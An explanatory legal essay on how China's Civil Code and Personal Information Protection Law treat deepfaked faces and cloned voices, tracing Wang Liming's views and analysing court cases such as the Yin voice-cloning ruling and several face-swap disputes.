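# Wang Liming on Deepfakes and Personality Rights in China's Civil Code

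## Who is Wang Liming, and what does the Civil Code say about faces and voices?

China's Civil Code brings together rules on property, contracts, family and civil wrongs that were previously in separate statutes. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, adopted it on 28 May 2020, and it took effect on 1 January 2021. One of its seven books covers personality rights, which are civil rights that protect the person rather than property, such as the rights to life, name, portrait, reputation and privacy. Two articles in that book are relevant to deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. Article 1019 forbids infringing a person's portrait right by forging the portrait with information technology, and Article 1023 extends portrait protection to the voice.

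Wang Liming, a civil law professor at Renmin University of China in Beijing, argued for years that personality rights should have their own book in the Civil Code. According to Southeast University's profile *Liming Wang(王利明)* (2026), he began teaching at Renmin in 1984, received his doctorate there in 1990, became a full professor in 1992 and is now vice president of the university. Chongqing University's *Adjunct Professors* (2020) lists him as vice president of the China Law Society and president of its Civil Law Research Association. Long before the Code was adopted, he gave a keynote on difficult problems in personality rights legislation at the association's first national congress, according to a bulletin of the China Civil Law Research Association (2012). Fang Shaokun and Cao Xiangjian's assessment of the draft book, *《民法典人格权编(草案)》的贡献与使命* (2019), also credits an older generation of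 civil lawyers, including Tong Rou and Jiang Ping, and notes that a draft code of 2002 already had a separate part on personality rights.

His part in the drafting is less clear. The Legislative Affairs Commission of the legislature's Standing Committee led the work, and five other bodies took part. One was the China Law Society, where Wang held senior office. Another was the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, whose civil code group published a case against the approach to personality rights that Wang favoured. A body's participation is therefore weak evidence of who wrote which clause. Fang and Cao come closest to calling Wang a drafter, but only in connection with licensing. They ascribe to "the draft's drafters" the view that the Code needed rules on the commercial use of names and portraits, and their footnote cites a 2018 article in which Wang commented on an internal draft. The evidence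 suggests that officials of the legislature wrote the forgery clause and that Wang supported it from outside.

### How forgery by information technology got into the Code

The first full draft went to the Standing Committee in August 2018. In *关于《民法典各分编（草案）》的说明*, the official explanation of that draft, Shen Chunyao (2018), who headed the Legislative Affairs Commission, summarized the portrait chapter in one sentence as covering the content of the right, licensing, and the situations in which others may reasonably use a portrait. Shen did not mention forgery, but told legislators that the drafters had left out matters that were still changing or on which there was not yet enough experience.

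Deepfakes fit that description rather well in 2018, but eight months later they were in the draft. On 20 April 2019 the personality rights part came back for its second reading with a ban on using technology to distort another person's picture or mimic their voice. Cao Yin (2019), in *Altering faces via AI deepfake may be outlawed*, a report for China Daily, quoted Shen as explaining that "some authorities" had pointed out that improper use of AI damages portrait rights and also harms national security and the public interest. Shen did not name the authorities.

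Alongside the change, Cao Yin described a video that had circulated that February, in which AI had replaced the face of the actress Athena Chu in a television series with that of another star, Yang Mi. Viewers found it both funny and worrying. A security specialist at the technology company Alibaba described a 2017 case in which hackers stole details from a driving-licence database and used 3D synthesis software to commit fraud. Shen mentions neither incident in the quoted explanation, so their link to the clause is plausible but not established. Wang's only remark in the article is that the rapid development of AI had made it "necessary to provide a solution through legislation". Cao Yin identifies him as a professor at Renmin and doesn't mention any role in the drafting.

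The part had a third reading in August 2019, and in December the Standing Committee merged all the parts into one draft code. Wang Chen, a vice chairman of the Standing Committee, explained that draft to the full legislature on 22 May 2020. In his speech, which the Party Committee Teachers' Work Department's *理论学习参考* (2020) reprinted for staff at Fudan University, he linked both provisions to the use of information technology for "deep forgery" (深度伪造) of others' portraits and voices, which infringed personality interests and could even endanger the public interest. Deep forgery is the ordinary Chinese term for deepfakes, and Wang Liming uses it too. The legislators' purpose is thus very clear, even though the term does not appear in Article 1019. The Code passed on 28 May by 2,879 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to NPC Observer's *2020 NPC Session A Guide to China's Civil Code*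 (2020).

Shen gave national security as part of the reason, which is odd because a civil code is poorly suited to protecting it. The code works mostly through private people suing one another.

### The articles in order

Article 990, near the start of the book, lists the personality rights in its first paragraph: life, body, health, name, portrait, reputation, honour and privacy, together with the right of companies and other organisations to their names. Its second paragraph is a general clause, under which natural persons also enjoy "other personality rights and interests" that arise from personal liberty and human dignity.

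A personality interest is an interest of the person that the law protects without naming it as a full right. *Personality Rights in China's New Civil Code* (2020), an English-language article by Wang and his Renmin colleague Xiong Bingwan, gives examples that Chinese courts had recognised case by case, such as the interest in mourning a dead relative. It also shows that these interests used to receive weaker protection than full rights. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court recognised privacy as a separate interest, so victims no longer had to show damage to their reputation. According to Wang and Xiong, however, victims could still obtain compensation only for serious infringements, and only from someone who had acted maliciously and not just carelessly. Privacy became a listed right in the Tort Liability Law of 2009.

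The portrait, by contrast, has been a listed right since the 1980s, and Article 1018 now defines it. In the English version from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a portrait is the "external image of a specific natural person" in video, sculpture, drawing or another medium, "by which the person can be identified". The test is whether the public, or a certain part of it, can tell which real person the image shows. The definition doesn't require a camera to have recorded the scene, so an AI-generated face can count as someone's portrait if people can recognise that person in it. Article 1018 also gives people the right to make, use and publicise their own portrait and to license others to do so.

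Article 1019 limits what others may do with a person's portrait. The first sentence of its first paragraph bars any organisation or individual from infringing another's portrait right by vilifying or defacing the portrait, or by "forgery by using information technology". The Chinese text ends this list with 等 ("and the like"), so other methods can fall under it. The second sentence sets a broader rule that nobody may make, use or publicise a portrait without the consent of the person portrayed, unless the law provides otherwise. Article 1020 supplies most of the exceptions, such as private study, unavoidable use in news reporting and the protection of the public interest.

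The second paragraph of Article 1019 deals with a narrower conflict, between the person in a picture and the copyright owner. Even a photographer who holds every right in a photograph may not publish, copy, distribute, rent out or exhibit it without the sitter's consent. Buying the copyright in a set of portraits is therefore no defence for publishing deepfake face swaps made from them.

Under the second paragraph of Article 1023, the relevant rules on portraits apply by reference to the protection of a natural person's voice. This means that judges apply rules written for portraits to voices, with adjustments they must work out themselves. This drafting technique saves the legislature from writing a separate chapter on voices. The Code does not define a voice, and the list in Article 990 does not include a right to one. Wang (2020), in *民法典的中国特色、实践特色和时代特色*, an article on the Code's distinctive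 features, accordingly calls the voice a new type of personality interest.

These provisions replaced a much shorter rule, Article 100 of the General Principles of Civil Law of 1986, which gave citizens a portrait right and forbade others to use a citizen's portrait without consent "for the purpose of profit" (以营利为目的). *旧法与民法典草案、民法典草案与民法典变动对比（人格权编）* (2020), a table comparing old and new provisions, shows that the new text drops the profit condition. Article 1019 also extends the prohibition, which had covered only use, to making and publicising portraits.

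Suppose a man puts his former partner's face into a pornographic clip and posts it for free. Under the wording of the 1986 law, he could have defended himself by saying he made no money. She could have sued over her reputation, which the 1986 law also protected, or relied on the Tort Liability Law of 2009, which listed the portrait right among the rights it protected. But she would still have had to get around the one provision that spelled out what others could not do with her face. Under Article 1019, whether he profited does not affect whether he violated her portrait right. The article also forbids making a portrait without consent, so she can act before he posts the clip.

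### The quarrel over a separate book

Scholars disagreed over whether personality rights should have a separate book in the Civil Code. In *人格权法自主知识创新的理论基础与制度表达*, a study of the book's theory, Peng Chengxin and Li Dongyu (2025) write that no scholar denied the importance of these rights, and they treat the dispute largely as a matter of legislative technique. Wang and Xiong reject the idea that it was a minor technical issue, and they mention that some critics thought such an unprecedented book might lead to political disturbance.

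Liang Huixing, a prominent civil law scholar, was among the opponents. In a 2018 article that Fang and Cao quote, he argued that people have personality rights whether or not a statute provides for them, however many types it lists. He held that these rights exist before the law, serve to defend the person, and are hard to define. A code needs rules for how rights to a house are bought, mortgaged and inherited, but nobody acquires a face by contract. Liang concluded that personality rights do not suit a statute about rights. The group at the Academy of Social Sciences inferred that the law's main task here is to remedy violations, not to confirm rights. Tort law provides such remedies, and the Code was already going to have a book on tort liability. NPC Observer reports the complaint that the new book wrecked the Code's coherence by collecting provisions that belonged elsewhere, chiefly in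 the tort book.

Fang and Cao answer Liang with Chinese legal history. The 1986 law did not mention personal liberty, and courts mostly did not protect it until the Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation in 2003. That gap is hard to explain if listing a right makes no difference. This is a good reply to the claim that lists do not matter in practice, though Liang could say that he was talking about what rights people have and not about what judges enforce. It is a weaker argument for a separate book, because a written rule from the court closed the gap without one.

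Wang and Xiong argue that the tort-law approach is now too narrow. They trace it to the nineteenth century, when photography in newspapers and advertisements first made personality a legal problem and lawyers in Germany and the United States responded with rights against intrusion. In their view, new technology calls for rules that prevent injuries as well as respond to them. They also argue that tort law does little for people who want to license their image. An actor who licenses his face for an advertisement has suffered no wrong, so tort law doesn't determine what the licence covers or how he can end it. The Code's book on personality rights addresses both questions. It lets a person license a portrait but not give up or transfer the right itself. If the terms of a licence are disputed, Article 1021 favours the person portrayed, and Article 1022 allows that person to end the licence for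 good reason.

The legislature sided with Wang's camp, but for different reasons. In his 2018 explanation, Shen justified a separate book by citing personal dignity, which the constitution protects, and a recent Communist Party congress that had called for the protection of personality rights. He did not include licensing or the limits of tort law among his reasons. Wang and Xiong concede that courts still have to test how much protection the book actually gives.

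The separate book on personality rights matters less to the victim of a face swap than the heated debate suggests. The drafters could have put the forgery sentence of Article 1019 into the tort book word for word, and she could have sued on it there. Most of her protection comes from the wording, which defines a likeness by whether the person can be recognised, bans forgery by name, and does not require a profit motive. The separate book matters more in the cases Wang and Xiong had in mind. An actor who let a studio scan his face for one film and then finds it in another has a licence dispute, and would rely on Articles 1021 and 1022. A victim who learns of a deepfake before it spreads would seek an injunction under Article 997, which is also in that book.

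The Civil Code's explicit protection probably matters most for voices. The Tort Liability Law already protected personal interests that it did not list, but Peng and Li point out that judges had to work hard to justify protecting a new one. The general clause in Article 990 makes this easier, and Article 1023 goes further for voices. Someone whose voice a company has cloned does not have to persuade the court that a voice deserves protection, and can start by arguing how far the portrait rules apply to it.

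## How does Wang apply these rules to deepfakes?

Wang wrote about imitated faces and voices before the legislature added them to the draft Code. In *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战* (Wang, 2018), a survey of the problems AI poses for civil law, he warned that AI could collect people's portraits and then spread and imitate them. His examples are mostly about collection. Cameras could now take pictures as good at night as by day, and facial recognition was already used to take payments, catch fugitives and dispense toilet paper in public lavatories.

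Wang discussed voices separately, along with facial expressions and bodily movements. Developers were building all of these into products that could imitate a person and hold a conversation, and he wrote that imitation without consent might infringe personality rights. He classed voices, expressions and movements as personality interests rather than named rights. He also wanted special rules on how AI gathers personal information, and he wanted the Code to take account of AI generally. He did not propose a ban on forged portraits, so the article shows that he saw the problem early but is not evidence that he supplied the clause.

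Wang's 2020 article on the Code's distinctive features presents Article 1019 as a ban on deep forgery. He explains briefly that AI face swaps had already harmed people's personality rights in several cases, so the personality rights book specifically prohibited the practice. He names none of the cases. He also writes that collecting someone's voice without authorisation, forging or altering it, recording it illegally and imitating it illegally may all be infringements. The list is broad, but its scope depends partly on the word "illegally", and Wang doesn't explain what makes an imitation illegal.

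### The data behind the fake

Articles 1019 and 1023 mainly address the deepfake itself. Making one requires pictures or recordings, and Wang had doubts about how the Code handles this source material. Wang and Xiong point out that leaked or hacked facial data may end up in deepfake videos. The Code protects biometric data as personal information, but no more strongly than it protects an email address. In 2019, the scholar Shi Jiayou had proposed that the Code label some kinds of information "sensitive" and protect them more strictly, but the legislature did not do so.

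Wang and Xiong questioned whether the law could effectively protect facial geometry, given how common facial recognition had become in China. They mentioned a law professor who used consumer protection law to sue a wildlife park for scanning visitors' faces at the entrance. Future plaintiffs could invoke the personality rights book instead, but Wang and Xiong left open whether that would give them stronger protection or just a different label for the same claim.

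A year later, the legislature dealt with much of this in the Personal Information Protection Law, which it adopted on 20 August 2021 and which took effect that November. Wang (2021) goes through the changes in a set of slides, *個人信息保護法的亮點與適用*. Article 28 classes biometric data as sensitive, along with data such as health records, bank accounts and all information about children under 14. Anyone who processes sensitive information needs a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and strict safeguards, and Wang regards the specific purpose as the core of the test. Processors must also assess the impact on the people concerned. If they cause damage, Article 69 presumes they were at fault unless they prove otherwise.

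The slides do not discuss deepfakes, but it is fairly easy to work out how the rules would apply. A company that scans thousands of faces to build a face-swapping product would have to show why it needed those particular people's biometric data. Using celebrities' faces would be easier to justify, because Article 13 allows reasonable processing of information that people have made public themselves. It is also somewhat unclear when an ordinary photograph becomes biometric data. Arguably, this happens only when software extracts a biometric measurement from the face.

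### An actress, a shop and a livestream

Suppose a shop sells face cream through a livestream. The host is an employee, but software gives her the face of a well-known actress, and a clone of the actress's voice reads out the prices. The actress hasn't agreed to the use of her face or voice.

She would begin with Article 1018, which asks whether a person can be identified from the image. If viewers recognise her, the face on the screen is her portrait, even though she never sat for the footage. The shop might widen the eyes and change the jaw a little to avoid liability, but that helps only if people stop recognising her. Her fans will probably still recognise her when most other people don't.

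She then has two arguments under Article 1019. The shop has forged her portrait with information technology, which Wang calls deep forgery, and it has made, used and publicised her portrait without her consent. Even if an old contract allowed the shop to print her photograph on its packaging, it would not obviously allow the shop to animate the photograph. Article 1021 requires courts to resolve doubts about a portrait licence in her favour.

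Her claim over the voice is harder to decide, because Article 1023 leaves judges to work out how to adjust the portrait rules. Liu Jingqi (2025) tries to specify how they should do this in *声音保护"参照适用"的教义解释*. Liu reads the article as letting judges borrow rules on everything except whether the voice has the status of a right, including rules from outside the portrait chapter. In Liu's view, they should depart from the portrait rules only where people infringe voices in a different way from portraits, or where the voice deserves a different degree of protection. In those cases, Liu would have judges apply Article 998, under which they weigh factors such as the parties' occupations and the act's reach, purpose and consequences.

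Most of the portrait rules the actress needs also apply to her voice. Consent means the same thing for a voice as for a face, and forgery means roughly the same. Smearing paint on a portrait has no obvious vocal equivalent, but she doesn't need one. Listeners must be able to recognise her, and according to WIPO (2025), the Beijing Internet Court accepted in 2024 that timbre, intonation and pronunciation can identify a speaker even when AI has generated the speech.

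The example is harder if the shop hires a woman who sounds like her instead of using her recordings. Lee and Sun (2026), in *Vocal Identity Under Siege by AI Voice Cloning Technologies*, describe two American disputes of this kind. In the 1980s Ford asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in an advertisement, and when she refused, it hired someone with a very similar voice. Midler sued, and a federal appeals court compared impersonating her voice to pirating her identity. In 2024 the actress Scarlett Johansson objected to a ChatGPT voice that many people thought resembled hers. OpenAI had earlier asked her to provide the voice, and she had declined. The company denied imitating her and said it had recorded a different actor. It withdrew the voice, and the dispute never reached a court.

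In this version, the shop has collected nothing and forged nothing, so the case under Wang's 2020 list depends on whether it has illegally imitated the actress. Recognisability can't be the only test. Lee and Sun note that two people with similar vocal anatomy may sound alike, and a woman born with such a voice should not need the actress's permission to sell face cream. A sensible court would look at what the shop was trying to do, including whether it asked the host to copy the actress's catchphrases or hinted that she was taking part. Neither Wang's list nor Article 1023 requires a court to consider this, though the factors in Article 998 include the purpose of the act.

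### The harmless fake

In a variant without the shop, a fan makes a flattering clip in which the actress appears to wish his friend a happy birthday. He charges nothing for it, and nobody thinks less of her because of it.

The fan made, used and publicised the actress's portrait without her consent, and Article 1019 forbids all three. He could argue that the previous sentence of the article forbids only *infringing the portrait right* by forgery, so she must show some further wrong, such as ridicule. That is a tenable reading of the sentence on forgery, but it doesn't affect the separate rule on consent. Wang's 2020 account is consistent with this result, since Wang mentions neither ridicule nor profit as a condition. A caption admitting that AI made the clip may prevent deception, but the fan would still need the actress's consent.

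So the fan infringes her right, and so does a teenager who puts a classmate's face on a dancing cartoon and sends it to one friend. This rule is very broad, but it is tolerable because judges decide separately how much the infringer owes. Under Article 998, they can consider the tiny audience, the friendly purpose and the lack of real harm. This still gives people little guidance in advance about what they may do with a face-swapping app.

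### News and satire

Two articles make exceptions for journalism. Article 999 allows reasonable use of a person's name, portrait or personal information for news reporting and "supervision by public opinion" (舆论监督), meaning scrutiny by the press and the public, where this serves the public interest. Article 1020 allows someone to make, use or publicise a portrait without consent when news reporting makes that unavoidable.

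A broadcaster that shows a few seconds of the face-cream livestream to warn viewers about it should be safe under both rules. But if a broadcaster has no footage of an argument between the actress and a shopkeeper and generates some, it should not be safe, because it is hard to see how a picture of something no camera recorded could be unavoidable.

A broadcaster that airs a deepfake because it believes the footage is real may also damage the reputation of the person depicted, and the Code has more detailed rules for reputation. Wang and Xiong explain that it generally exempts news reporting from liability for reputational damage but requires reporters to carry out a reasonable review. Article 1026 lists factors for judging that review, including the credibility of the source, whether the reporter investigated material likely to cause controversy, how urgent the story was, the capacity to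 check it, and the cost of doing so. The article doesn't mention portraits, but a judge could sensibly use the same factors to decide whether a broadcaster used a portrait "reasonably" under Article 999.

The broadcaster must also comply with data law. Wang notes in his slides that Article 13 of the Personal Information Protection Law permits processing within a reasonable scope for news reporting in the public interest. Zhang Wenliang and Liu Yuqi (2024), in *论个人信息保护中的"新闻例外"*, think the balancing mechanism behind this exception is far from established and that courts and journalism's own professional standards both have to help define it.

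Satire has less support in the Code, since neither Article 999 nor Article 1020 mentions it. Article 1020 has an exception for personal study and art appreciation, but it covers the use of portraits that are already public, and a deepfake creates a new one. A satirist would have to defend the video as supervision by public opinion, or under the residual exception for acts that protect the public interest. Either argument might work for a fake speech mocking an official's broken promises, but would be weak for a sketch that is merely funny.

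The wording of Article 1019 makes satire harder to defend, because it bans vilifying a portrait (丑化, literally "making ugly") as well as forging one, and a good satirical deepfake may well do both. Article 1020 only removes the need for consent, and the ban on vilification and forgery doesn't mention consent, so the exceptions may not apply to it. The best answer is that nobody infringes a right by doing what the Code permits, so the exceptions should limit all of Article 1019. That seems right, but satire would still have to fit one of the exceptions. Wang and Xiong observe that the Code has no explicit provision on public figures and leaves room for courts to develop a rule. They are writing about reputation, but a similar rule for portraits would help protect satire of the powerful.

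### A borrowed walk

In 2018 Wang grouped expressions and movements with the voice. Of these, Article 1023 includes only the voice. The omission hardly matters if the shop's software also copies the way the actress raises an eyebrow, because the expression appears on a face that viewers recognise and the portrait rules already cover it.

The rules are harder to apply when someone copies a person's movements without her face. For example, a game studio might record a dancer's distinctive walk from her videos and give it to a cartoon fox, and her admirers would recognize it at once. She could argue that Article 1018 covers her "external image", not just her face, but that argument is hard to apply to a fox. Otherwise she would need to rely on the general clause in Article 990, which refers to human dignity.

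Liu Shuchen (2024), in *對《民法典》第990條第2款“一般人格權”的憲法解讀*, gives her claim some support. Liu reads the clause in the light of the Chinese constitution and takes dignity to concern how a person appears in society, including their outward characteristics. A recognisable walk fits that description well. Wang and Xiong would have the court assess the social circumstances and balance the interests of everyone affected. Her claim could fail at this step, because other dancers and animators have an interest in being able to move the same way. Wang's 2018 remark supports only the view that she has an interest the law could protect, and her position would be much weaker than that of a singer whose voice had been cloned.

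### Should the voice be a full right?

Several scholars think Wang's classification understates the importance of the voice. Ye Ying (2024), in *AIGC背景下我国声音保护的法律路径完善*, argues that a voice is highly identifiable, that people can record and reproduce it, and that no other personality right covers it. Ye would therefore make it a specific personality right, including the right to use one's own voice and to license it. Yin Maokun and Li Yunbin (2024), in *人工智能时代声音侵权的私法规制*, already regard it as an independent right with economic and emotional value. The American court in Midler's case expressed a similar intuition when it wrote, "A voice is as distinctive and personal as a face."

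The history of privacy is also evidence against Wang's choice to call the voice an interest, since victims had much weaker protection when privacy was only an interest. Ye would have an overwhelming case if the label still had that effect. But Article 1023 applies the portrait rules to the voice, and the portrait is a full right. Under those rules, the actress doesn't have to prove malice before she can object to the clone. Yin and Li, who reject Wang's label, also say victims should rely on the portrait rules.

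Zhuang Xiaoyan (2024), in *论新型人格法益的权利化*, writes that turning new interests of this kind into rights makes the law more certain and helps to balance protection against other people's freedom to act, but that the interests often have unclear boundaries and it is uncertain what a claimant must prove. Even if the legislature declared a right to one's voice, for example, a judge would still have to decide whether the shop may hire the soundalike host.

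Other laws and proposals divide the subject differently. The Civil Code of Quebec treats the voice as part of privacy, according to *Protection of Voice Actors' Rights and Interests in the Context of AI*. A study from the China Trademark Association, *人格标识商品化权研究*, suggests using unfair competition law to protect the commercial value of faces, names and voices. That could suit the actress, whose voice is used to sell products, but it offers much less to a retired teacher when someone clones her voice to ask her relatives for money.

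Wang has continued to write about AI and infringement, including in *再论生成式人工智能的侵权风险及其应对* (2026). *在守正创新中构建中国自主的民法学知识体系* (Wang and Zhang Hao, 2025), a review of the previous year's scholarship, reports an unnamed scholar's view that the voice should be protected as a statutory personality interest. This interest would be distinct from intellectual property, from the American right of publicity (the right to control the commercial use of one's identity), and from full personality rights such as portrait and privacy. Wang and Zhang do not endorse this view, but it is close to what Wang wrote in 2020.

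The disagreement makes little practical difference in a simple case of voice cloning. It could matter when protecting the voice conflicts with something else, such as another performer's livelihood or a comedian's impression. Liu Jingqi's reading allows judges to depart from the portrait rules where the voice ranks lower, and a judge who treats the voice as "only an interest" may find it easier to rule against the speaker. That might be the better result in the comedian's case.

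## How have Chinese courts decided cases of swapped faces and cloned voices?

Chinese courts have protected people against voice cloning without settling whether people have a full right in their voice. The Beijing Internet Court decided the leading case, which concerned a voice actor named Yin, on 23 April 2024. Marks & Clerk, a patent and trademark firm, calls it China's first ruling on infringement by an AI voice.

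### The Yin case

Yin had recorded audio for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings. The media company passed the audio to a software company, which used a single recording to build a text-to-speech product that could read any text aloud in Yin's voice. The software company sold the product on another firm's cloud platform. An app company obtained it through a reseller, connected it to its own platform and offered the voice to users unaltered. The Beijing Internet Court (2025) gives its own account of the case in *涉人工智能典型案例*, a collection of eight AI cases.

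A friend tipped Yin off, according to SLW's *China's Beijing Internet Court Recognizes Personality Rights in Generative AI Case*. Cao (2025) reports in *Top court upholds voice rights, curbs AI misuse* that her voice was by then in online audiobooks. She traced it to the app company's platform and sued all five companies.

The media company and the software company had a data agreement with each other and said they had permission, but nobody had asked Yin. The court held that the media company's rights in the recordings did not include a right to let others use AI on Yin's voice, so it could not pass on that right. This is similar to Article 1019's rule on photographers who own the copyright in a portrait. WIPO lists that article as a relevant provision, along with Article 1023 on voices. Marks & Clerk concludes that a company needs specific, explicit authorisation to use a voice commercially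 with AI, and that a general copyright licence is not enough.

Yin also had to show that people could identify her from the synthetic voice. The court asked whether the general public, or the public in the relevant field, could connect the voice with her by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation style. The judges compared the synthetic voice with hers in court and found them highly consistent. The software company had used only her voice to make the product, which also helped her case.

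The five companies came out of the case very differently:

| Company | Its part | Apology | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media company | Owned the recordings and supplied the audio | No | Yes |
| Software company | Cloned the voice and sold the product | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud platform operator | Ran the platform where the product was on sale | No | No |
| Reseller | Ordered the product for the app company | No | No |
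| App company | Offered the voice to its own users | Yes | No |

The media company and the software company had to pay Yin 250,000 yuan jointly; according to WIPO, she had asked for 600,000. The app company did not have to pay because it had bought the product at a reasonable price and had good reason to think that someone had cleared the rights. It still had to apologise because it had used her voice without her consent. The media company was at fault but did not have to apologise; Yin had asked only the software company and the app company for apologies.

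The Supreme People's Court made Yin a typical case in May 2025, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025). A typical case is an example that a Chinese court publishes for other courts. It doesn't bind them, but it strongly suggests how the highest court wants them to decide.

### Who has to recognise the voice?

Eight months after Yin won, another voice actor lost. He had sued in the Chengdu Railway Transport No. 1 Primary Court, believing that "Meng Shuai", a synthetic voice in an app, was a copy of his own. According to Marks & Clerk, he submitted four voiceprint reports (comparisons of the acoustic features of recordings) that gave the two voices similarity scores of 88 to 95 per cent. The company submitted two reports, with scores of about 63 and 65 per cent. It said it had trained its model on open-source or properly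 licensed data and had not cloned anyone's voice.

The judges listened to both voices and agreed that they were similar. But they didn't think the general public would connect the synthetic voice with the actor, and they gave no weight to the voiceprint reports. They said the actor should tolerate similarity "within reasonable limits". Neither side appealed.

Marks & Clerk criticise almost all of this, and treat voiceprint results as objective evidence of whose voice it is. The court's handling of the voiceprint evidence was more defensible than they allow. The two sides' reports differed by more than 20 points on what should have been the same question, which is a good reason not to rely on either. A voiceprint score is also a software measure of how similar two recordings are, while the legal test is whether people recognise someone.

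Their other objections are stronger. Most people who hear a voice actor in an advertisement don't know who he is, but the advertisers who hire him do. If only recognition by the general public counts, an actor without a famous voice will nearly always lose, however exact the copy. The test in Yin avoids this by also counting recognition by the public in the relevant field. The Supreme People's Court has endorsed that judgment.

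The Chengdu court also never established whether the company had used the actor's recordings, which matters a great deal to whether he should have to tolerate the similarity. If the company built the voice from other people's recordings, the similarity is like that between two strangers who happen to sound alike. But it's hard to see why he should tolerate any similarity if the company used his recordings. Only the company knew whose recordings it had used, and the court didn't make it disclose its data. Yin didn't have this problem, because the software company admitted using only her voice.

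Familiarity can also help a claimant. In another case in the Beijing collection, the plaintiff, Li, was well known for advice on education and parenting. Videos selling books on family education used footage of Li's lectures with a cloned voice. The court compared the voices by the same three features as in Yin, and added that Li's reputation in the field and the subject of the books made viewers more likely to connect the voice with Li. The case might have been slightly harder if the videos had sold an unrelated product, such as car tyres, and had not included the footage. The bookseller had hired a promoter to advertise the books, and the court held the bookseller jointly liable for the videos.

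### Two face-swapping apps

The cases on faces use the same idea of identifiability. Two of them are similar but differ in whose face appeared in the finished material.

The first case reached the Chongqing No. 1 Intermediate People's Court, which gave final judgment on 19 May 2023. WIPO's summary describes an app that let paying members swap faces using other people's pictures. Its operator had added photos and videos of a man named Peng without his consent. Peng could be identified in them, so the court could decide the case largely on the consent rule in Article 1019. It mentioned that the operator sought profit, although the Code no longer requires a profit motive. Peng had asked for more than 50,000 yuan and received 3,000 yuan and an apology.

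The judgment also deals with an excuse that app companies are likely to try, which is that they are the wrong defendant because their app is no longer in the app stores. Judges can then check whether people can still get the app elsewhere, whether anyone is updating it, and who runs it and collects the fees.

The Beijing Internet Court announced a different result on 20 June 2024. The plaintiffs, Liao and Wu, made short videos in traditional Chinese dress, according to Global Times' *Beijing court rules 'face-swapping' app infringed on personal information* (2024). A company turned their videos into templates that let paying users insert a face. It replaced the plaintiffs' faces with other people's before uploading the templates, but the make-up, hair, costumes, movements, lighting and camera cuts still matched the originals.

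The court found no infringement of the portrait right. It reasoned that a portrait must identify a particular person, and that anyone watching the template would identify the person whose face was now in it. A costume or a camera cut is not part of a person in the way a face is. Liao's followers may well have recognised her video, but that is different from recognising her. The court also rejected the argument that the company had forged her portrait, which follows from the same reasoning, since the fake template didn't portray her.

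The plaintiffs won on their personal information claims instead. To make the template, the company had to collect footage showing Liao's face, and an algorithm had to blend features from a new photograph with the features and expressions in the original. The court treated this as processing her personal information, so the company needed her consent even though a third party had supplied the face-swapping technology.

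The court reached both results by applying identifiability at different stages. Replacing Liao's face defeated the portrait claim because viewers can't identify her in the finished template. But the replacement was also part of the company's processing of her personal information, and the company was liable for that processing because the material it worked on identified her.

This seems right, but the plaintiffs were probably most annoyed that someone else was making money from their work, and it leaves them without a remedy for that. Sun Mingxi, one of the judges, told Global Times that whoever held the rights in that work could rely on other claims. The Supreme People's Court has since included a face-swapping judgment by the Jiading court among its typical intellectual property cases of 2024 (China Justice Observer, *SPC's 2024 Typical IP Cases Include AI Face-Swap Ruling*, 2025). But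 Sun Hui's study of 41 judgments on commercial deepfake apps, *深度伪造商业应用软件的权利侵害及制度因应* (2025), finds that copyright legislation for short videos is still lacking, and that individuals have far fewer resources for litigation than the companies they sue.

In the template judgment, the court described a portrait more broadly than the result suggests. It said that a portrait centres on the face but may also involve a distinctive part of the body, a voice, or a particular movement that people readily recognise. This helps the dancer whose walk is used for a cartoon fox, but only a little, because Liao's movements were also in the template and did not help her.

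### Cartoons and companions

A picture doesn't have to be realistic to count as a portrait. Another plaintiff in the Beijing collection, Cheng, belonged to a WeChat group for photographers. A fellow member, Sun, used AI to turn Cheng's profile photo into an anime-style picture in revealing clothes and posted it to the group. The court found that the face shape, pose and styling closely matched the photo, and that members could identify her from these features and the surrounding conversation.

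Context is also used this way in cases that don't involve AI. In *虚拟数字人系列之二*, He Jun, Song Wei and colleagues at Han Kun Law Offices (2022) describe an earlier typical case in which an article showed only a silhouette of a well-known entertainer. The silhouette counted as a portrait because the rest of the article made the entertainer's identity obvious.

After Cheng told him to stop, Sun privately sent her more pictures, in which she had wooden legs or three arms. For these, the court relied on her dignity under the general clause on personality rights, not on her portrait right. That is slightly surprising, because Article 1019 forbids *making* a portrait without consent, even if no one else sees it. Perhaps the judges thought humiliation described the injury better. Someone who sends a degrading deepfake only to its victim can still be liable.

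The general clause also mattered in the oldest of these cases, which concerned a bookkeeping app with an "AI companion" feature. Users could create a companion with a name and picture and choose its relationship to them, such as girlfriend, brother or mother. Many chose a famous television host named He and uploaded pictures of He, and the company's algorithms recommended the character to other users. Users could also "train" the companion by supplying text and images, which the app sorted and used in conversation, including flirtatious lines.

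The app used He's name, so there was no doubt about identity, and nobody had to forge a face. The court found that the company had infringed the rights to name and portrait by using He's whole public persona without permission. It also found that the company had violated He's dignity and freedom, because the app let strangers assign He any relationship they liked and feel that they were talking to the real person. The company argued in effect that users had done this, but the court held that the app's design had encouraged and organised them. The Supreme People's Court made this a typical case on 11 April 2022, according to *SPC Releases Typical Cases on Protection of Personality Rights* (Yu, 2022).

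### Article 4 of the 2026 opinion

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance to all courts on AI disputes, the 24-article *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*. Because China has no general AI law, the court set out how judges should apply existing statutes, including the Civil Code. Article 4 covers swapped faces, cloned voices and digital versions of the dead.

Its rule on faces applies when someone uses AI to process a person's name, portrait or similar attributes without consent, generates a virtual figure identifiable as that person, and uses or publicises it. Courts should uphold the person's claim unless the law provides otherwise. The rule does not require profit, ridicule or deception. Under a separate sentence, using such a figure or a synthetic voice for improper acts or false statements infringes the right to reputation if it lowers people's opinion of the person or of someone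 else.

Article 4 is narrower in one respect than Article 1019, which forbids making a portrait as well as using or publicising it. Article 4 doesn't clearly cover a man who generates a pornographic deepfake of a colleague and keeps it on his own computer. The colleague could still sue under the Code, because the opinion sets out which claims courts should uphold but doesn't require them to reject all others.

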